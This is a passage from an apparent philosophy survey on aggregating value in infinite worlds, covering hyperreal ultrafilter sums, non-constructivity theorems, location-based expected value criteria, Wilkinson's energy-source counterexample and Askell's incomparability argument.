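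Pivato (2011), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, derives addition itself. The main axiom, separability, says that when two worlds agree at some locations, what happens there doesn't affect how the worlds compare. Pivato proves that comparisons between worlds that differ at only finitely many locations satisfy separability and Finite Anonymity exactly when, on some scale of local value, the better world has the greater sum. The scale is essentially unique, and no ultrafilter is involved. This supports aggregative consequentialists, since neither axiom mentions addition.

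Pivato adds a continuity axiom to compare worlds that differ at infinitely many locations. Roughly, x is better than y if there is a "large" collection of finite sets of locations such that replacing y's values with x's on any one of them is an improvement, whatever the values elsewhere. A collection is "large" if it belongs to an ultrafilter that the axiom takes as given. Someone who prefers another ultrafilter will accept a different continuity axiom, and the derivation gives neither party a reason to change.

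Pivato defines the ultrafilter on finite sets of locations instead of positions in a list, so the locations need no order and the method, unlike Ord's version, can be applied to persons. But the total then depends on the ultrafilter where it previously depended on the order. Suppose infinitely many people have lives worth 1 and infinitely many have lives worth −1. If a list of them has two happy people for every miserable one, an ultrafilter that favours the initial stretches of that list makes the world infinitely good, while one that favours the initial stretches of a list with the reverse proportions makes it infinitely bad. Pivato shows how to find ultrafilters that respect many further rearrangements, including shuffles within fixed blocks, but no ultrafilter can respect all rearrangements without violating Pareto.

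### Averaging over ultrafilters

If there is no reason to prefer one ultrafilter, it is natural to try giving weight to all of them. Ord illustrates the idea with 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, … and whose hyperreal total is ω/2 + 1/2 if ω is odd and −ω/2 if ω is even. If half the ultrafilters make ω odd and half make it even, the average is

½(ω/2 + 1/2) + ½(−ω/2) = 1/4

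The infinite parts cancel, leaving 1/4. Ord observes that Abel, Euler and Borel summation, three established ways of giving values to divergent series, also give 1/4. Abel's method, for example, multiplies the terms by powers of a number x just below 1. The resulting series, 1 − 2x + 3x² − 4x³ + …, equals 1/(1 + x)², which approaches 1/4 as x approaches 1.

The cancellation treats the odd ω and the even ω as the same number, although they belong to different systems. We can avoid this by staying in one system and averaging over neighbouring positions. Giving weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the running totals at N, N + 1 and N + 2 gives exactly 1/4 for every N, even or odd, which removes the dependence for this series. The same weights don't work for Bostrom's world, with its running totals of 1, −1, 0, …, because they give −1/4, 0 or 1/4, depending on N.

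Averaging over longer and longer stretches works for every repeating cycle, but not for oscillations that keep slowing down. Suppose a running total is 1 at positions 1 to 9, −1 at positions 10 to 99, 1 at positions 100 to 999, and so on. The total equals 1 at about 9% of the first 99 positions, 91% of the first 999 and 9% of the first 9,999. This share never settles, so we can't use it to weight the two answers.

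A general average would need a weight for every set of positions, representing the share of ultrafilters that count the set as large. Finite sets would have weight 0, the set of all positions would have weight 1, and the weight of two sets combined would be the sum of their weights if they had no positions in common. Proving that such weights exist again requires more than the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and dependent choice. Ord says that defining a suitable average is challenging and leaves the idea as a possibility.

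### Every complete ranking has a similar cost

Averaging could not have given an explicit and complete answer for a more general reason. An averaged total would still satisfy Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity, and economists have shown that every complete ranking of infinite streams with these two properties is non-constructive. This result is the best defence of the hyperreal approach against the charge of arbitrariness, because rival complete theories cannot avoid the axiom of choice either.

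Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that no such ranking has an explicit description. Zame and Lauwers confirmed versions of the conjecture, and Dubey's *Fleurbaey–Michel conjecture on equitable weak Paretian social welfare order* (2011) determined for which ranges of local values the conjecture holds. All three results concern complete and transitive rankings that satisfy Finite Anonymity, but they differ in the version of Pareto they use and in the values a location may have.

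| Theorem | Version of Pareto | Possible local values | The ranking implies the existence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zame | A world better at every location is better | All reals from 0 to 1 | A non-measurable set |
| Zame | Strong Pareto | 0 and 1 | A non-measurable set |
| Lauwers | A world better at infinitely many locations and worse at none is better | 0 and 1 | A non-Ramsey set |
| Dubey | A world better at every location is better | Any range containing a copy of the positive and negative integers in their usual order | A non-Ramsey set |

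A non-Ramsey set is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it. Proving that such a collection exists, like proving that a non-measurable set exists, requires more than dependent choice. Zame also proves that no ranking defined by a formula can be shown from the standard axioms to satisfy the conditions.

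Zame's proof for local values of 0 and 1 uses coins again. Suppose a ranking satisfies the conditions and is measurable, so that events defined in terms of it have probabilities.

1. Generate two worlds, x and y, by independent tosses of a fair coin at every location. By symmetry, x is as likely to be better than y as y is to be better than x.
2. Reordering finitely many locations in either world changes neither event. By another zero–one law, due to Hewitt and Savage, each therefore has probability 0 or 1.
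3. They cannot both have probability 1, since they exclude each other. So both have probability 0, and x and y are almost certainly equally good.
4. It follows that there is some fixed world x* to which a random world y is almost certainly equal in value.
5. Now reverse the coin at y's first location. The result, y′, is just as random as y, so it too is almost certainly equal in value to x*, and hence to y.
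6. But y and y′ differ only at the first location, so by Strong Pareto one is better than the other.

The contradiction shows that the ranking is not measurable. In a correction with the same title as Zame's paper, Greinecker and Nielsen disprove another of its theorems, that any ranking with this kind of impartiality leaves almost all pairs of worlds tied or unranked. Their counterexample is a complete ranking that satisfies both principles and strictly ranks almost every pair. The mistake doesn't affect the proof above, because the faulty step is valid for measurable rankings.

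Whether a ranking can be given explicitly depends on which version of Pareto it must satisfy. Lauwers gives an explicit ranking for worlds whose local values are all non-negative whole multiples of some fixed amount. It ranks each world by the value at its worst location. A world that is better everywhere has a better worst location, so the ranking satisfies the weakest Pareto principle in the table. But it ignores benefits at locations other than the worst, which an aggregative consequentialist cannot accept.

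So an aggregative consequentialist who insists on Strong Pareto, Finite Anonymity and a complete ranking has no explicit alternative. This doesn't show that every alternative needs an ultrafilter. Lauwers shows that if a free ultrafilter exists, so does a complete ranking of this kind, and that if such a ranking exists, so does a non-Ramsey set. Dubey and Laguzzi (2020), in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*, show that such a ranking requires strictly more of the axiom of choice than non-Ramsey or non-measurable sets do. Serafin (2024), in *On Strongly Equitable Social Welfare Orders Without the Axiom of Choice*, replaces Pareto with a preference for narrower gaps between the better and worse off. Assuming that a further axiom about very large sets is consistent, Serafin proves that a complete and finitely anonymous ranking with this preference can exist without any free ultrafilter.

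The theorems don't give a reason to prefer one complete ranking to another, either. Lauwers recalls Hermann Weyl's remark that a non-constructive proof announces a treasure without revealing where it is, and adds that in this case nobody will ever reveal it. Two people who accept every axiom in the table can still disagree about whether Arntzenius's world is infinitely good or infinitely bad, and nothing can settle their disagreement. The defence also depends on requiring the ranking to be complete. Overtaking satisfies Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity and is defined without the axiom of choice, but it leaves some pairs of worlds unranked.

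## Ranking acts without choosing an ultrafilter

If there is no ethical reason to choose one ultrafilter over another, we could assert only what is true under all of them. Bostrom takes a step toward this approach by suggesting that our intuitions about (1, −2, 1, …) are themselves indeterminate, and Ord explicitly adopts the approach. Other philosophers compare acts without using hyperreals.

### Claims that hold under every ultrafilter

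Ord calls a claim determinately true if it holds under every free ultrafilter, determinately false if it holds under none, and indeterminate otherwise. Take S = 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, which equals (ω + 1)/2 or −ω/2, depending on the ultrafilter. The claims that S is infinite, that its absolute value is less than ω, and that S − S = 0 are all determinately true, but the claim that S is positive is indeterminate. So it is determinately true that a world with these local values is either infinitely good or infinitely bad, but indeterminate which.

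On this reading, one world is better than another exactly when the first overtakes the second. The ranking is no longer arbitrary, but it is also no longer complete. Since we can state it without mentioning ultrafilters, it is unclear what the hyperreal numbers add.

Hyperreal totals show how much worlds differ in value. The worlds (1, 1, 1, …) and (0, 1, 1, …) differ by exactly 1. A world worth 1 at positions 1, 4, 9, 16, … and 0 elsewhere has a total of √ω, rounded down to a whole number, which is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. Overtaking ranks these three worlds but doesn't show that the gap between the first two is finite and the gap between the second and third is infinite.

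Hyperreal totals also give expected values, which Bostrom wanted because a ranking of worlds alone cannot guide a choice between gambles. But for gambles with finitely many outcomes, the running totals used to rank the worlds give the same answers. In Bostrom's gamble, once n is at least 2, act A's running total after n locations is n + 2, and act B's expected running total is pn + (1 − p)(n + 3) = n + 3 − 3p. B is therefore ahead by 1 − 3p, which gives the threshold of 1/3 without any hyperreals. In general, one act has the higher expected total under every ultrafilter exactly when its expected running total is higher from some position onward.

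Ord largely accepts the charge that the method is just "asymptotics in disguise", a way of describing how sequences behave in the long run, but he replies that the same is true of irrational numbers. Mathematicians can construct π from sequences of fractions. We could avoid treating it as a number by saying only that the areas of many-sided polygons approach the area of a circle, but this would make mathematics needlessly cumbersome. The comparison is fair for the claims that Ord counts as determinate, but not for the others, because a sequence of fractions that approaches π determines one real number, while the sequence 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, … represents 1, −1 or 0 depending on the ultrafilter.

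Gambles with infinitely many outcomes cause more trouble. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value. Ord adds these contributions in order of prize size. The prizes no larger than n contribute log₂ n, rounded down, so the gamble is worth log₂ ω, rounded down. Doubling every prize ought to double this value, but the result falls short by 2, because each doubled prize enters the sum later. Trebling the prizes gives a shortfall of 3 or 6, depending on the ultrafilter. Ord acknowledges this kind of defect in the method and suggests arranging the outcomes from worst to best and adding up by probability instead.

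A more basic worry is that hyperreal values violate the continuity axiom. The axiom requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. In the earlier choice between Y and a gamble on X or Z, every positive real probability of Z made the gamble worse than Y. Ord would either give up the axiom or restate it with infinitesimal probabilities. But von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed continuity when they derived expected utility, so someone who drops it needs another reason to rank gambles by expected value.

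Continuity rules out infinite differences in value from the start, so it would be odd to insist on it here. Versions of the theorem without continuity represent preferences by lists of expected values, and rank two lists by the first entry where they differ. These theorems support taking expectations, but they don't determine how to value an infinite world.

### Adding differences in expected value

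Arntzenius compares acts directly, and his main proposal does so using growing regions of space and time. One act is better than another if, wherever the region starts, the act's expected value within the region eventually stays higher by at least some fixed positive amount. This is close to the comparison of expected running totals, except that the condition must hold for every starting region.

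Arntzenius also describes a simpler criterion that doesn't require ordering the locations. Wilkinson (2020) quotes it in *Infinite aggregation and risk* as the "Weak Location Criterion". It subtracts the second act's expected value at each location from the first act's, then adds up the differences. The first act is better if the sum is positive and absolutely convergent, meaning that it would stay finite even if every negative term were made positive. Such a sum is the same in any order.

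Suppose an act has a one-half chance of giving someone 2 extra units of value and no other effects. The difference in expected value between the act and doing nothing is ½ × 2 = 1 at that person's location and 0 everywhere else. These differences sum to 1, so the act is better. This holds even if the rest of the world has running totals of 1, −2, 3, −4, …, because the criterion uses only the sum of the differences.

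The criterion also favours the earlier rescue with an endless random aftermath. The differences in expected value are 1, 0, 0, 0, …, so the rescue is better by 1.

Whether the criterion ranks two acts depends on whether the total gain (the sum of the positive differences) and the total loss (the sum of the negative ones) are finite. If both are finite, the criterion compares them. If only the gain is infinite, the sum diverges to positive infinity in every order, and Arntzenius's wording does not rank the acts, even if one makes everybody better off. Meacham fixes this in *Too Much of a Good Thing* by counting such a sum as positive. If both are infinite, some orders of addition favour one act and some favour the other, or the sum has no definite value, so neither version ranks the acts.

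Meacham's example of harmful order-dependence compares an option in which infinitely many babies have well-being 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, … with one in which every baby is at 0. If we add the differences in numerical order, the sum is about 0.69. If we take five even-numbered babies for each odd-numbered one, it is about −0.11. (Meacham uses four, but the sum is then exactly 0.) Since no order of the babies is morally special, Meacham condemns an act only if all orders agree. Both options are therefore permitted here.

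Another of Meacham's cases shows a drawback of this caution. Babies stand in an endless row, numbered by the integers. One act gives each positive-numbered baby 9 and the others nothing, while the alternative gives every baby 1. If we compare totals over growing regions, the first act comes out better, because it gains 8 on one side for every 1 it loses on the other. If we reduce the 9 to 1.1, the second act comes out better. Meacham's rule permits both acts in both versions. He defends this by questioning the intuition that the two halves of the row are equally large.

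### Matching locations across possible worlds

To subtract one act's value at a location from another's, we need to know which locations in the two possible worlds correspond. Jonsson (2021) observes that Arntzenius takes no position on whether the ultimate locations are people, times or something else.

Meacham's own proposal, direct difference taking, starts from whatever the underlying moral theory counts as a contribution to value, such as a moment of pleasure or a whole life. It pairs these contributions one-to-one across the possible outcomes, following our ordinary judgements about who or what is the same. An unpaired contribution is compared with 0, so a happy child who exists in only one outcome still counts. The rule adds the differences in expected value and forbids an act if the sum is negative for every order of addition and every acceptable pairing.

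The choice of pairing can matter as much as the choice of ultrafilter. Suppose stealing candy from every baby changes their levels from (2, −1, 2, −1, …) to (1, −2, 1, −2, …). If we pair each baby with itself, leaving them alone is better by 1 for every baby, and the theft is wrong. If we pair the first baby with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, the differences are 4, −2, 4, −2, …, and the rule doesn't rank the two acts. We have a reason to prefer the first pairing, because it compares how the same baby fares under each act, but we have no comparable reason to prefer one ultrafilter to another.

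The result also depends on how we group contributions. If Meacham's babies with levels 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, … contribute value in pairs instead of singly, the contributions are 1/2, 1/12, 1/30, …. These are all positive and add up to about 0.69 in any order, so the rule now forbids reducing everyone to 0. Meacham leaves the choice of units to the moral theory, so direct difference taking is only as definite as the theory it extends.

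His strongest criticism of Arntzenius's growing regions is that they give crowding too much weight. Infinitely many people could live in one-metre cubes with miserable lives worth 1/1,000 each, or in one-kilometre cubes with lives worth 1,000 each. Everyone is a million times better off in the larger cubes, but the smaller cubes hold a thousand times more value per unit of volume, so they rank higher whichever growing regions are used. Direct difference taking compares each person's welfare in one outcome with their welfare in the other, so it ranks the larger cubes higher.

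Meacham also points out that a growing region cannot cross between disconnected spacetimes, and that Arntzenius's method needs regions of the same size in every possible outcome. An agent who is unsure of the structure of spacetime may be unable to match the sizes.

### Better prospects for everyone, a worse world for certain

Wilkinson argues that taking expectations at each location violates a basic principle of decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Betterness. Under this principle, one act is better than another if every possible outcome of the first is better than every possible outcome of the second.

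His counterexample is a new energy source. People form successive blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If humanity uses the source, it benefits one block, which is the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. Each person in that block gains 2. Earlier blocks gain nothing, and pollution harms everyone in later blocks, with each person losing 1/2 in the block of two, 1/4 in the block of four, and so on. Each later block therefore loses 1 in total, and since there are infinitely many of them, every possible outcome is infinitely worse than not using the source.

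Someone in the second block has a 1/4 chance of gaining 2 and a 1/2 chance of losing 1/2, for an expected gain of 1/4. The expected gain per person is 1 in the first block, 1/4 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on, and these gains add up to 2 across everyone. So the location-by-location rule recommends the energy source, although the source is certain to make the world infinitely worse.

The conflict can arise only with infinitely many possible outcomes, because a weighted sum of finitely many losses is always a loss. Meacham explicitly assumes finitely many states, so the example falls outside the stated scope of direct difference taking. Hyperreals don't avoid the problem if we extend them to this case through expected running totals. Those totals rise towards 2, so the energy source has a positive expected total under every ultrafilter.

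One could accept the energy source because it improves everybody's prospects, and reject Guaranteed Betterness. Wilkinson's best argument against this replaces each outcome with an equally good one. In the first outcome, for instance, the gain of 2 and the losses of the next two blocks cancel, so a world with zeros in the first three blocks and the same losses afterwards is just as good. If we replace every outcome in this way, no location has a positive expected gain, and the rule now rejects the energy source. An aggregative consequentialist, who cares about acts because of the worlds they produce, will find it hard to accept that the verdict changes when the values and probabilities of the outcomes do not.

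Ord faces a similar conflict over the St Petersburg gamble, which has an infinite expected value even though every possible prize is finite. He thinks we should probably abandon the principle that a gamble cannot be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.

Wilkinson reverses the order of calculation. Choose one world as a baseline, add up each possible world's differences from it, and only then weight these sums by probability. For the energy source every sum is negative infinity, so leaving it alone is better. When the sums are finite, the method works like ordinary expected value. Suppose an act gives even odds of (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, …) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …), while the alternative guarantees (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …). Taking the second world as the baseline, the three worlds score 5, 0 and 2. The gamble's expected score is 2½, which beats 2. (Wilkinson's manuscript prints 4½.)

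A second version of the rule compares infinite differences by whether one is at least some multiple of another. A small change to a gamble can still leave it unable to rank two options. It ranks an even chance of 2 everywhere or 0 everywhere above the certainty of (1, 0, 1, 0, …), but if the chance of 2 everywhere falls slightly below one half, the order-free version cannot rank them. Wilkinson proposes combining the rule with a stronger ranking of worlds, such as one that uses positions in space and time, but this makes the results depend on order again.

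### Askell's four-world argument

Askell argues that much of this silence is unavoidable. Her argument uses four axioms.

- **Pareto:** Strong Pareto applies to any two worlds that contain the same people, with people as the locations.
- **Transitivity:** if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.
- **The Permutation Principle:** for any pair of worlds, there is another pair that is exactly like it except that the people have exchanged roles in any way we choose.
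- **Qualitativeness:** if two pairs of worlds differ only in which particular people play which roles, the same ranking holds in both.

Clement and Stormy are worlds like Balmy and Blustery, except that they have no people in common. Each of Clement's islands has three happy people for every miserable one, and each of Stormy's has the reverse, so Clement looks clearly better.

Suppose we divide Clement's people into the happy (A) and two infinite groups of the miserable (B and C), and Stormy's people into two infinite groups of the happy (D and E) and the miserable (F). All six groups are countably infinite, so we can pair the people in A one-to-one with those in D, B with E, and C with F. If each person exchanges roles with their partner, we get two new worlds, Clement* and Stormy*, with the same islands and weather but each other's people.

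| World | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clement | 1 | −1 | −1 | – | – | – |
| Stormy | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Clement* | – | – | – | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Stormy* | 1 | 1 | −1 | – | – | – |

Suppose Clement is at least as good as Stormy.

1. Stormy is better than Clement* by Pareto, because they contain the same people and group E is better off in Stormy.
2. Clement* is at least as good as Stormy* by qualitativeness.
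3. Stormy* is better than Clement by Pareto, because group B is better off.
4. By transitivity, Clement is better than itself, which is impossible.

So Clement is not at least as good as Stormy. A pairing in the opposite direction shows that Stormy is not at least as good as Clement, so the two worlds are incomparable. The same argument applies to any two worlds with countable populations and no people in common, if both have infinitely many people at the same lowest level of well-being and infinitely many at the same highest level. Askell extends it to many pairs of worlds that share some or all of their people.

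A complete hyperreal ranking must therefore violate one of the axioms. It is transitive because it orders worlds by numbers, and it can't violate the Permutation Principle, which concerns which worlds are possible, not how good they are. If the locations are places or times, the ranking violates Pareto for persons, as the case of Balmy and Blustery showed. If we instead add up well-being along a fixed list of named people, the ranking satisfies Pareto but violates qualitativeness. For example, if it ranks Clement above Stormy, Pareto requires it to rank Stormy* above Clement*, so the ranking reverses when people exchange lives.

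Declining to choose an ultrafilter doesn't avoid this conflict. Adding up island by island favours Clement under every ultrafilter, as it favoured Balmy, so the determinate ranking puts Clement first. Taking differences directly doesn't rank this pair, in line with Askell's result, because comparing each person with 0 gives infinite gains and infinite losses.

Askell thinks each axiom is harder to give up than completeness. Without qualitativeness, a world's value could depend on whether it contains a particular person or someone exactly similar. Without transitivity, world A could be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Rejecting the Permutation Principle would mean denying that some exchanges of roles are logically possible, and it would restore completeness only if the exchanges the argument needs were never possible.

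But accepting incomparability leads to what Askell calls "highly troubling puzzles" about permissible action, for consequentialists and non-consequentialists alike. Suppose curing a sick child would also change the lives of endless later generations, so that infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose, and the two outcomes are incomparable. If an act is wrong only when some alternative has a better outcome, the agent may leave the child sick. If an act is permissible only when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative's, both curing the child and leaving the child sick are wrong. Askell argues that many such problems affect our decisions even if we think it extremely unlikely that the universe contains infinitely many people.
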